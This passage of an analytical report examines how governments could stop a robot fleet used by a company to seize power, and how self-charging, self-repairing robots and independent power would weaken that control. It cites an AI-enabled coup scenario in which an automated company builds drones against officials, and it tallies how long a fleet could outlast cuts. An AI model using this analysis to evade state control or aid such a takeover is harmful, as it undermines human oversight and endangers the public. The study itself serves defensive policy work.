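
### Harm to people who rely on the service

The more people rely on a fleet, the more certain officials need to be before they stop it. Let p be the chance that the company succeeds if nobody intervenes, q the share of that danger that a cut would remove, L the damage if the company succeeds and K the damage from the cut itself. On these terms, cutting is worthwhile if

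p × q × L > K

Suppose L is $100 billion and q is one half. If stopping a taxi service costs $100 million, officials should act once p exceeds 0.2 percent. If the robots also stock shops and staff hospitals, and stopping them costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Money is a poor measure of deaths or of a lost democracy, but the example shows why officials wait longer as dependence grows, since they need more evidence and gathering it lengthens D.

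A narrower cut would lower K. Officials could suspend the network connections of delivery vehicles but leave hospital robots connected, if they knew which connections belonged to which robots. They could also arrange in advance for other companies or human staff to take over essential work. These arrangements cost money every year, and a government that hasn't needed them for decades may stop paying for them.

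People may accept more hardship if they support the reason for it. Berliners went without power and water in 1920 because workers chose to strike against the putsch. If an unpopular government stopped food deliveries because of a danger few people could see, many would probably side with the company.

### Stopped vehicles that block roads

A halted robotaxi fleet can obstruct a city, as happened in Wuhan when an outage stopped only about a hundred cars. A company that resisted might order its cars to stop in traffic.

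How much the stopped cars would block the roads depends partly on which support officials cut. If they cut the power to San Francisco's depots and the cars had the usual mix of charge levels, the 1,200 cars would run out of charge over about 18 hours, or about 65 an hour. If a tow truck needed an hour for each car, 65 trucks could keep up. If officials cut the network instead, all the cars might stop within minutes, and the same trucks would need more than 18 hours to clear them. These estimates are high because many cars would probably get off the road by themselves. Even so, cutting the network would stop the fleet sooner but leave more cars in the way at once.

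Cutting supports is a poor response if the company's aim is to block roads, because a car without power blocks a lane as well as a charged one. Officials would have to tow the cars either way. The cut would at least keep the company from moving them to new places, and the city would probably be passable again within a day or two.

### A government that depends on the company

A government might buy so much from a robot company that stopping the fleet would also stop the government's own work. Suppose the robots carry supplies for public hospitals, which have enough in stock for five days, and the company can bear the loss of its fleet for nine days. If the government cuts the fleet's power, it will be under pressure to restore power before the company gives in.

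The company also depends on the state's contracts, courts and roads. Some international relations scholars argue that mutual dependence discourages coercion. Farrell and Newman reply that networks tend to leave one side much more dependent than the other. In this case, the less dependent side would probably be whichever could hold out longer. A company that wanted to overthrow the government would also care little about losing state contracts.

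Governments can limit the problem before a conflict begins, for example by buying from two companies or keeping larger stocks. But one large supplier is often cheaper, and companies that profit from the arrangement lobby to keep it. Similarly, Farrell and Newman argue that a state's ability to leave a network depends partly on how independent it is of the businesses that benefit from that network.

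### Divided officials

Officials who disagree may never order a cut, and then a short running time doesn't matter. Some may help the company. Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts by officers in the political elite were much more likely to succeed than attempts by officers outside it. A company with allies at the top of a government would probably have a similar advantage. If its allies included the president, D could be longer than the company would need to carry out any plan.

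Even loyal officials may hesitate to cut these supports. A utility manager who disconnects the depots could lose their job or go to prison if the company wins, so it may seem safer to wait and see what others do. During the Kapp Putsch, nearly all the senior officers the defense minister consulted refused to order their troops to fire on the rebels. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, Orbach writes, but Yeltsin's supporters convinced people that the army was deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

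A cut could therefore matter before any robot's battery ran out. If the depots lost power an hour after the government ordered it, other officials would see that people still obeyed the government and might decide to obey it too. If everyone ignored the order, those officials would be less likely to obey.

One authoritative person can sometimes end the uncertainty. In Tokyo in 1936, the army turned against the rebels once the emperor made his opposition clear. Orbach uses this case to argue that Singh underrates civilians and ideology, and notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. Civilians mattered in Turkey too, where crowds surrounded the tanks and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

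Rules made in advance could reduce the need for agreement during a crisis. For example, five officials might be split, with two wanting to stop the fleet, two supporting the company and one undecided. If stopping the fleet takes three votes, it keeps running. If the robots instead need a new permission every day, and issuing it takes three signatures, the same split stops them. Requiring daily permission works only if the company can't remove the check from its software. Officials deadlocked over something unrelated could also halt a fleet that had done nothing wrong.

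## How far can robots already charge, repair and build themselves?

As of late 2026, robots do much of their own charging, a little of their own cleaning and almost none of their own repair. Warehouse robots have driven themselves to their chargers for years, but people still have to plug in robotaxis. Robots also do part of the work of building new robots, while people and outside suppliers do the rest.

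In the table, "commercial use" means operators rely on a method in daily work, "demonstrated" means a company has shown it working, and "researched" means it exists only in laboratories.

| Task | State in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Docking and charging of warehouse robots and drones | Commercial use | Repair docks, replace worn batteries |
| Wireless charging of robotaxis | Demonstrated | Plug the cars in |
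| Robotic plugs for robotaxis | Demonstrated; one launch planned for 2027 | Plug the cars in |
| Battery swaps on cars at a fixed station | Commercial use | Maintain the station |
| Battery swaps by a humanoid on itself | On sale; reliability over months unclear | Repair the robot and its dock |
| Cleaning a robotaxi's cabin | One robot reportedly at work | Nearly all cleaning |
| Inspecting tires and bodywork | Commercial use for vans | Most checks on robotaxis |
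| Diagnosing faults | Commercial use for common faults | Trace rare ones |
| Replacing parts other than batteries on another robot | Researched | Nearly everything |
| Assembling robots | Commercial use for some steps | Many of the remaining steps |

### Charging

Automatic charging is easiest when one company designs both the robot and the dock. A warehouse robot drives to a charger at a known location and connects through metal contacts. Several companies sell boxes that open for a drone, charge it and release it for its next flight. In October 2025 Figure presented a humanoid that charges through coils in its feet at 2 kilowatts, which would fill its 2.3 kWh battery in just over an hour.

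Robotaxis mostly charge through plugs designed for people to use. In Austin, Tesla's staff plug in the cars, after moving any that stopped too far from the charger, according to IT之家's *特斯拉拟用Optimus为Robotaxi充电，终极目标无线充电* (2026). Tesla said in 2024 that its two-seat Cybercab would support only wireless charging, which it demonstrated at up to 25 kW, according to Popa's *Tesla is building Superchargers only its robotaxis can use* (2026). At that rate, the car's 48 kWh battery would take about two hours to fill. But the Cybercab now has an ordinary charging socket behind its rear bumper, because Tesla still needs the chargers it has already built. A planned hub in Austin would open with 48 plug-in chargers and might add wireless ones in a second phase, according to 快科技's *Cybercab首发倒计时！特斯拉新充电站曝光* (2026).

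A robotic plug would work with existing cars. The Dutch company Rocsys plans to launch one in 2027, according to Latam Mobility's *Dutch Engineering Outpaces Tesla and Waymo*. Its arm slides along an overhead rail, finds a car's charging port with a camera, opens the flap and plugs in. One arm can serve up to ten parking bays, Electrek reports, and Rocsys claims that at least 99.9 percent of attempts succeed in live environments. In a depot where 200 cars each charged one and a half times a day, a 99.9 percent success rate would mean about one failure every three days, and a 99 percent rate would mean three a day. An arm that got stuck could block several bays.

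Rocsys also claims that its system can improve labor efficiency by as much as 75 percent in a 50-bay depot, according to Axios' *Rocsys unveils robotic robotaxi charging system* (2026). If that means each worker could look after 75 percent more cars, the depot would need 43 percent less labor per car, so more than half of the human work would remain even at the claimed maximum.

### Swapping batteries

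A machine can also swap an empty battery for a full one. The Chinese carmaker NIO had more than 3,000 automatic swap stations by 2025. Once the car is parked in the station, machinery removes the battery from below and fits another within about five minutes. This is probably the largest commercial example of machines replacing a major part of a vehicle. It works because NIO designed the cars and stations together, so the battery and its fastenings are always in the position the machinery is built for.

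Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, changes its own battery. *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a July 2025 demonstration video in which the robot walks to a station, removes its depleted battery, places it in a dock and inserts a fresh one. The robot carries two batteries, so one can power it while it changes the other. UBTECH says the swap takes at most three minutes. If a battery lasted two hours, swapping would take up about 2 percent of the robot's time.

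A company's video can't show how often a battery swap fails over months of work. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), so its robots are more than prototypes. But the German research institute MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests. Battery swapping lets Walker S2 work at night but doesn't make it faster, and MERICS cites UBTECH's own estimate that the robot is at most half as efficient as a human worker.

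### Cleaning and inspection

IT之家 reported in July 2026 that Tesla had installed a cleaning robot at its Austin robotaxi hub and was already using it. The report relies on regulatory filings that a Tesla enthusiast found. The robot is a large arm that changes its own tools and can vacuum dust, wipe the touchscreen with microfiber, and pick up bottles or a forgotten backpack. Picking up a bottle is much easier than cleaning vomit out of a seat seam. The filings are decent evidence that the robot exists, but judging how well it works would require knowing how many cars it cleans and how often staff step in.

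Inspection is further along, at least for damage a camera can see. In 2023 Amazon began installing drive-through scanners that photograph the tires, underbody and bodywork of its delivery vans. People still inspect the cars at robotaxi depots, according to Huge Magazine's *RoboDock Builds Robots That Charge and Inspect Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), an article about a start-up that wants to automate this work. Rocsys told Axios that it also plans to automate cleaning and inspection, but only in the longer term.

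### Finding the fault

Computers already diagnose common faults. Cars store error codes, and factories use software that recognizes a worn bearing from its vibration. AI models can also search the logs of a whole fleet for patterns that a technician would miss.

Rare faults are harder, partly because false alarms outnumber them. Suppose one car in 1,000 has a certain fault, and a test detects it 99 percent of the time but also flags 1 percent of healthy cars. In a fleet of 1,000, the test would flag about 11 cars, and someone would have to examine them all even though about 10 would be healthy.

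Large fleets make it easier for software to learn to diagnose faults, because they produce more examples. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about every two weeks in a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 190 miles a day. Software could learn from about 28 cases a year, while mechanics at an independent garage might never see one. But many diagnoses require physical work. To find a loose connector, a technician may wiggle a cable and watch whether the signal returns. An AI model can suggest that test, but a person or a capable robot has to carry it out.

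### Replacing parts on another robot

Apart from battery swaps, repair of one robot by another is still mostly at the research stage. The trade site IIoT World lists tool changing, multi-step assembly and work under a car's body among the jobs that humanoids can't yet do commercially. A typical repair needs all of these. The factory jobs humanoids do well are repetitive, such as moving totes, feeding parts to a machine or placing components at a test station.

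Collision repair is harder for a robot than assembly because the damage varies. On an assembly line, every bolt is in the same place and takes the same force to tighten or remove. After a crash, one bolt may be bent, another rusted and a third hidden behind a crumpled panel. A technician changes the plan as the damage comes into view, but a robot that has learned a fixed sequence may fail at the first bolt.

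The Cybercab's battery cells sit in modules filled with a hardened compound, which makes single cells hard to replace. But a workshop can replace one module without replacing the whole battery, according to 快科技's *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026). A robot could probably learn to replace modules much sooner than it could learn to repair cells. The fleet would still depend on the factory that makes the modules.

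A humanoid robot needs hands to repair other machines, but hands are among its first parts to break. In September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, but their hands broke and their AI couldn't generalize to new tasks (Lambert, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, 2026). A workshop staffed by such robots would spend much of its time repairing them. Musk explained in October that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). One of his goals is that the robot shouldn't wear out after a month of use.

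Robots wouldn't have to master every repair to greatly reduce a fleet's need for human technicians. Suppose each robot needs a repair every 30 days on average, and other robots can do a share f of those repairs. Each robot then needs a human repair only every 30/(1 − f) days on average. The last column applies the simple decay model to a fleet that has lost all its technicians but still has spare parts.

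| Share of repairs that robots can do | Average days between human repairs | Half the fleet has stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 21 days |
| 50% | 60 | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 300 | 7 months |
| 99% | 3,000 | Nearly 6 years |

Raising the share of repairs that robots can do from 90 to 99 percent adds far more to the time a fleet can run without human help than raising it from zero to 90 percent. Those last repairs are also the hardest to automate because they include rare faults and unusual damage.

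### Robots on robot assembly lines

Robots have long helped to build other robots in factories, which are more orderly than repair shops. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robot arms to make new ones since at least the early 2000s, and has reportedly left parts of its factories unattended for up to 30 days at a time.

UBTECH opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 with the slogan "robots building robots". The factory can produce one humanoid every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH sold only 921 of its larger models in the first half of the year, so it probably won't need the factory's full capacity soon.

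The humanoids at Liuzhou work with human operators to unload and stack pallets, load machines and carry materials. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) reports that final assembly uses robot arms, driverless carts, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators. Power-assisted manipulators normally help workers hold heavy objects, which suggests that people still do much of the assembly. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the robots as assisting with manufacturing, testing and storage, which is more accurate than the slogan.

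*China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (Electrical Technology, 2026) uses the same slogan for a plant run by the carmaker XPENG, and *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) uses it for one run by Agile Robots. The hours of human work in each finished robot, including hours at suppliers, would be a better measure of how far robots build themselves.

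The Cybercab's final assembly line has only about 25 fully automated stations and is close to 80 percent automated by Tesla's figure, 快科技 reports. Part of the gain comes from a simpler product, since the car has fewer parts than a Model Y and no paint. The percentage also leaves out making chips, tires and glass elsewhere. Suppliers for Tesla's Optimus robot can't keep up with even a few hundred robots a week, Lambert reports.

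### The robot metabolism experiments

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University worked with very simple robots that could rebuild themselves (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They set two rules. The robots could get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and people could supply only energy and material, with the material in the form of robots or robot parts.

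Each module, called a Truss Link, is a bar that weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimeters. A magnetic sphere at each end turns freely, so two bars can connect at almost any angle. To let go, a bar pulls the magnet back into its shell. A single bar can only crawl forward and backward. Seven of them grew into a larger robot in these steps:

1. Three bars joined into a triangle and three into a star.
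2. The triangle attached itself to the star, which made a diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a small ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

With the stick, the tetrahedron moved 66.5 percent faster down a 10-degree slope. Its speed, calculated from the published measurements, rose from about 11 to 18 centimeters a minute. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The larger robot was also much less steady and tended to veer off its path.

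In another experiment, the tetrahedron replaced its walking stick, a bar treated as having a flat battery. It first latched onto a fresh bar. The "dead" bar then contracted, let go and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new bar after about three minutes and was walking again after about six. It replaced the whole module, as the NIO stations do with batteries, rather than repairing the old one.

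The group also tested whether robots could reassemble themselves after crawling off a 30-centimeter ledge and coming apart. Some succeeded, but several attempts failed, in some cases because bars rolled away. The magnets separated before any parts broke, so the test did not cover recovery from broken parts.

The robots needed more human help than the two rules suggest. An operator controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. The bars had no cameras or other sensors for finding one another. People also built the track, with its slopes, carpet, ledge and obstacle, and adjusted it over 37 attempts at forming the tetrahedron. After the last adjustment, it took six tries to form the first tetrahedron. When one robot lifted others like a crane to help them form a tetrahedron, 3 of 10 attempts succeeded on the final setup. Operator errors,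 weak batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections were common causes of failure.

To see what would happen without an operator, the group ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail formed in 44 percent of them, helped by starting positions that favored it, but the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues expect that it would with more time. They may be right, but a fleet needs repairs sooner than random movement would provide them. The experiments show that robots can exchange modules designed for the purpose, but not that they can notice a fault or decide what to do about it.

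### Closure

The Truss Links made none of their own parts. Each contained more than $200 of materials, including purchased motors, batteries and a microcontroller. Closure measures this dependence on outside supplies, and its theory is much older than the experiments.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined it in a store full of parts, with four components:

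1. A constructor builds any machine from a description of it.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller starts the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine.
4. A description specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The constructor reads the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

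Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but his machine took ready-made parts from a store. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group asked whether a factory could make the parts as well. Its design began with a 100-ton "seed" of machines on the Moon, according to Freitas (1981). The seed would mine the soil, refine it, make parts and use them to grow. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the study's chapter on the factory, proposes that the finished factory would build duplicates of itself that could do the same, though people would still control it remotely.

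*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's full report, distinguishes two tests of closure. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of thing it needs, and quantitative closure if it can make enough of each. To prove that a factory can make all its own parts, engineers would have to list every part down to the last screw and spring, count each type, and show that the factory could produce that many. The study group considered closure plausible but did not prove it this way.

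Closure by mass can look impressive while a system remains completely dependent. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid contains 100 grams of computer chips, and robots can make everything else. Closure by mass is then 99.8 percent, but without the chips the robots can't finish a single humanoid. If c is the closure by mass, one ton of imports is enough for

1 ÷ (1 − c) tons of robots

At 90 percent closure, one ton of imported parts is enough for 10 tons of output. In the humanoid example, one ton of chips is enough for 600 tons, or 10,000 robots. Imports that light would be easy to store, so the useful measure is how long the stock of the scarcest part would last.

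Chips are an extreme case because the machines that make them are harder to build than a robot. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. One of its machines weighs more than NASA's 100-ton seed and contains about 100,000 parts from specialized suppliers, who need specialized machines of their own. Robots could use older chips for many functions. Making those takes simpler equipment, but it still requires very pure materials and very clean rooms. Robots that assembled their own bodies could easily still be decades of industrial development away from making their own processors, unless AI greatly sped up that work.

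### What people in the field expect

People are most optimistic about charging. Neha Palmer, the head of Terawatt, told Axios that the technology for automated plugging already exists and isn't very complicated. Her company builds robotaxi depots and would benefit from it, but her view is plausible because the task is narrow and the car can park in the right place. Some caution is still warranted, because a charging arm that Tesla showed about a decade ago never reached the market, according to InsideEVs.

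Musk expects Tesla to solve the problems with the hands, durability and AI of Optimus, its general-purpose humanoid, around the end of 2027. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, has said that Optimus might later service vehicles. The AI may improve quickly, especially since Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks. Durability is harder to speed up because some failures appear only in real work, even though engineers can run a hand day and night to imitate years of use.

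Wyder and colleagues call applications of robot metabolism "distant but inevitable". They argue that people won't be able to maintain the growing number of increasingly complex robots, so robots will have to look after themselves. This would be a strong incentive to develop the technology, but it doesn't guarantee that the technology will arrive. Companies could also train more technicians or make robots cheap enough to discard.

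Earlier forecasts of self-building machines were too optimistic. In 1980 the NASA engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, outlined a 20-year program to develop and demonstrate them. A NASA summer study recommended a factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. The idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters" at the time, according to a remark quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). NASA never built the factory, which is better evidence of a lack of funding than of a flaw in the design. Today's companies have far better AI and a commercial reason to automate each step. They will probably automate charging within a few years, then the exchange of standard modules. Repair of unusual damage will probably take longer, and chipmaking longest.

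## What would self-maintaining robots change for state control?

If companies automate depot work first and chipmaking last, governments will probably lose their means of controlling robot fleets in the same order. Some years from now, ordering a contractor to withdraw its staff may no longer stop a fleet, but banning chip sales to the fleet's operator could limit its growth for much longer. Robots would also replace people who might refuse an order or report a crime, and a government can't restore that check by seizing a depot.

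### What happens to each support

At today's ratio, Waymo's 4,000 cars need about 1,400 depot workers. If robots did 90 percent of the work, 140 people could do the rest, and at 99 percent, 14 people could. A company could employ that many directly, choose them for their loyalty and pay them very well. But the remaining work wouldn't all be in one place. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, points out in Asterisk that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. A fleet with 20 depots might likewise need a technician at each.

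Robots would still need somewhere to park and charge, but if they could install chargers, they might open a new depot much sooner. Suppose cars can run for one day without their chargers, and robots working around the clock cut the time to set up new ones from 30 days to 5. The fleet would then stand still for 4 days instead of 29. Officials would have to find and close new sites faster than the robots could build them.

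Self-maintenance does much less to reduce robots' dependence on communications. Robots that can repair each other perfectly still stop within minutes of losing their mobile connection if their software requires one. Robots could replace failed servers, and AI models could answer cars' requests for help, but both would still depend on data centers that police can find.

| Support | What self-maintenance changes | What a government could still do |
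|---|---|---|
| Technicians and cleaners | The fleet needs few or none | Very little |
| Depots | The company can open new ones faster | Close sites one after another |
| Power | Robots can build and maintain the company's own plant | Occupy the plant, cut its line or stop its fuel |
| Spare parts | Robots fit parts and salvage old ones, but chips and magnets still come from outside | Block sales and imports |
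| Remote operators | AI models in data centers can replace them | Shut down the data centers |
| Servers | Robots can replace failed machines | Seize or disconnect them |
| Network | Very little | Order carriers to disconnect the fleet |

### How long a stock of outside parts lasts

Once robots do the repairs, a fleet's running time depends mostly on parts that it can't make. A stock of S parts still lasts S/u days if the fleet uses u a day, and the part that runs out first sets the limit:

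T = the smallest S/u of any essential outside part

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 humanoids that repair each other would probably have to buy precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the number in a typical humanoid at 20 to 40. The table assumes 30 per robot, and its other figures are guesses.

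| Outside part | Number in the fleet | Average life | Used per day | In stock | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 300,000 | 5 years | 164 | 30,000 | 6 months |
| Battery packs | 10,000 | 2 years | 14 | 5,000 | 1 year |
| Main computers | 10,000 | 20 years | 1.4 | 1,000 | 2 years |

The fleet runs short of reducers after six months, so storing more computers wouldn't help. Doubling the stock of reducers would add six months, but then the battery packs would run out too.

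A shortage of reducers would stop the robots gradually. Each robot has 30 reducers and would break down every 61 days on average, and half the fleet would have stopped six weeks after the stock ran out. But the other robots could take the good reducers from the stopped ones. If any reducer fitted any joint, this would keep half the fleet working for another three and a half years, though worn-out batteries would probably stop many robots sooner. But reducers come in several types and sizes, so the fleet would shrink faster.

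An embargo would slow the fleet's growth much sooner than it would interrupt maintenance. A stock of 30,000 reducers could maintain 10,000 robots for six months but would be enough to build only 1,000 new ones.

China's government is the best placed to impose such an embargo on many parts. China has 90 percent of the supply of permanent magnets for humanoids' motors and 40 percent of the supply of precision bearings, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. Actuators, the motor units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. If robots replaced the technicians at an American depot, American officials would lose one way to stop the fleet, but China could still slow its growth by withholding magnets.

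More of this supply chain may move to the United States. In July 2026 the US communications regulator announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026). If companies then bought robots from factories in the United States, American officials would gain some power over fleets, though less if those factories still imported their magnets.

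### Could a fleet produce its own electricity?

A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis uses about 345 MWh a day with its sensors and computers on, an average of 14.4 MW. A solar plant needs a much higher maximum output than that, because it produces nothing at night and little under heavy cloud. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum. NLR's *Utility-Scale PV*, a set of estimates from a US energy laboratory, puts this factor between 21.1 percent in the least sunny American counties and 33.5 percent in the sunniest. In the sunniest counties, the fleet would need

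14.4 MW ÷ 0.335 ≈ 43 MW of solar capacity

To find out how much land this takes, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 American solar plants on satellite images. Plants whose panels turn to follow the sun had a median of 0.18 MW per acre, which gives

43 MW ÷ 0.18 MW per acre ≈ 240 acres

In the least sunny counties, the same fleet would need 68 MW and about 380 acres. At the median energy yield Bolinger and Bolinger found, 394 MWh per acre a year, it would need about 320 acres. Their sample ends in 2019, and newer panels probably need less land.

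These areas include only the panels. At one large plant in Nevada, the panels took up 945 of the 1,375 acres the developer leased. If a plant in a sunny county produces 60 percent of its yearly average in December, a company with no other source of electricity would need about 400 acres of panels to charge its fleet that month. If half the charging happened after dark, the company would also need around 43 container batteries of 4 MWh each.

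A company with enough money could build all this, but it couldn't hide it. *United States Large-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Database* (Fujita, Ancona and colleagues, 2023) uses aerial images to map the location and boundaries of ground-mounted American solar plants of 1 MW or more. Police could take over the substation where the panels' output comes together, or cut the line to the depots, without occupying all 240 acres. That line might be long, because few cities have hundreds of empty acres near their robotaxi depots. If the electricity traveled over the utility's wires instead, the fleet would still depend on the utility.

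The company could spread the panels over 50 warehouse roofs, with less than 1 MW on each. None of these sites would be in the database. The panels would still be visible from the air, but officials would have to shut down 50 sites instead of one, and a short action might be over before they finished.

Humanoids need much less energy. A thousand of them working around the clock would use about 11 MWh a day, which 8 acres of panels could supply in a sunny place. One very large factory roof might be enough, and officials would then have to enter the building to cut the power. But machine tools and furnaces can use far more electricity than the robots that tend them, so a factory that made the robots' parts would probably need a much bigger power plant.

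### People who can refuse

A technician can refuse to work on a machine, tell the police about it, or go on strike, but a repair robot does these things only if someone has designed it to.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that rulers and would-be rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could change this. Today, building a private army takes many workers and a long time, so others would notice and stop it. An automated factory like the one in Davidson's scenario would have no such workers. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Workers were able to cut off Berlin's electricity during the four-day Kapp Putsch because nobody could replace them in time.

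The political scientist Gene Sharp had worked out the underlying theory decades earlier. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources, all of which depend on other people's cooperation:

- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- those people's skills and knowledge
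- habits of obedience and shared beliefs
- property, money, transport and communications
- the means to punish people who disobey

Robots could replace most of the helpers and their skills, run the transport and, if armed, carry out the punishments. They couldn't make people believe that a company has a right to govern, but a company with enough robots might govern for some time without that belief.

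Sharp also argues that for refusal to succeed, many people must refuse at once, keep refusing when they are punished, and have organizations of their own, because a united leadership can deal with isolated people one by one. Depot workers don't meet these conditions very well, because contractors move many of them between depots at short notice and they have little chance to organize.

Reporting a crime takes only one person, so the number of workers matters in a different way. If each of n workers would independently report a serious crime with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

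1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5 percent, the chance of exposure is over 99 percent with 1,400 workers, but only 7 percent with 14. Automating the first 90 percent of the work would still leave 140 people and about a 50 percent chance of exposure. A company could therefore remove most of its workforce and still run a considerable risk. The risk would become small once only a handful of carefully chosen people remained.

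The calculation assumes that every worker knows about the crime, but contractors rarely know what a fleet is for. Someone who plugs in a car can't see why the dispatch software sends it across town. If only one worker in 20 saw anything suspicious, the chance of a report from 1,400 workers would fall to 30 percent. This is a good reason not to treat today's depot workers as a strong safeguard, although they see the machines up close and would probably notice if someone fitted weapons to them. The engineers who write the dispatch software are much better placed to notice a change of purpose, but AI models that write code could replace them without any progress in robotics.

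A company without workers still has owners and managers. Police can arrest them, and courts can freeze their accounts. These powers have been enough so far because robotaxi companies have accepted the authority of courts and regulators, but they work only while the police are stronger than the company. Forethought imagines a government trying to break up a fully automated company, whose chief executive responds by ordering the robots to make tiny drones that neutralize key military and government officials. The scenario assumes technology that doesn't exist yet, but it shows why the authorities would need to act before the factories switched to making weapons.

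Seizing the buildings wouldn't bring back the people who might have given a warning. The government would also have no technicians to explain the system or change sides, so it might find the robots harder to use. If it did learn to use them, they couldn't refuse its illegal orders either. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with an automated economy could ignore its people, as some rulers with oil money already do.

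Forethought would build part of the lost check into the machines. It proposes that AI systems follow the law, refuse to help anyone give other systems secret loyalties, and keep logs for people to review. It also proposes that several independent companies supply the AI that develops military systems. In robot fleets, repair robots could refuse to fit weapons and report the request. Outside inspectors would have to test the software regularly, since the company that profits from the robots also writes their rules. These refusals would be worth very little unless the inspectors had full access, in which case they could be more dependable than a frightened employee's.

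### How soon could this happen?

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI and robots could make production grow very fast. He starts from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no workers for many more factories. If AI could do all human work and robots supplied the labor, the economy could put its output into more robots, factories and power plants. Binder calculates that physical production could then double about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. The first doubling of overall production would take several years, because the economy would start with few robots and too few machine tools to make them.

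Binder also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), he has designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labor could double within weeks. If capacity doubled every three weeks, one megawatt would grow in about 16 weeks to the 43 MW that 3,000 robotaxis need. The design exists only on paper, and Epoch AI notes that few people have studied how hard specific future technologies would be to build.

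Binder argues that workers freed by robots can do the tasks that robots can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a good argument that production can grow, but a weaker one that it can become independent of human workers. Everyone would then be doing tasks that production depended on and robots couldn't do, so a strike could be more effective than it is today.

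Denain and Rivière give reasons to expect slower change, at least at first. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that a year's global output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They mostly leave out robots building robots, so their figures are a better guide to the first few years than to later ones.

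Lee's doubts are mainly about reliability. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, it doesn't matter how cheaply a factory can make the robot. He also thinks companies will often prefer simple machines with a person nearby to do the last few percent of the work. Another problem is that much practical knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, other people might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

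In January 2026 Cotra wrote that fully self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. AI's rapid progress supports Cotra's expectations for software, but the hands on Tesla's robots keep breaking, which supports Lee's doubts about hardware.

A government could lose much of its control long before it's clear whether either forecast is right. Robots that plugged in cars, cleaned them and exchanged standard modules would replace most depot staff. Stored parts could last for months or years, so a company that needed its robots for 30 days wouldn't have to make its own chips. Even if Lee is right about chip factories and mines, a government's power over the labor a fleet depends on could fade within a decade.

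### Would a company pay for independence?

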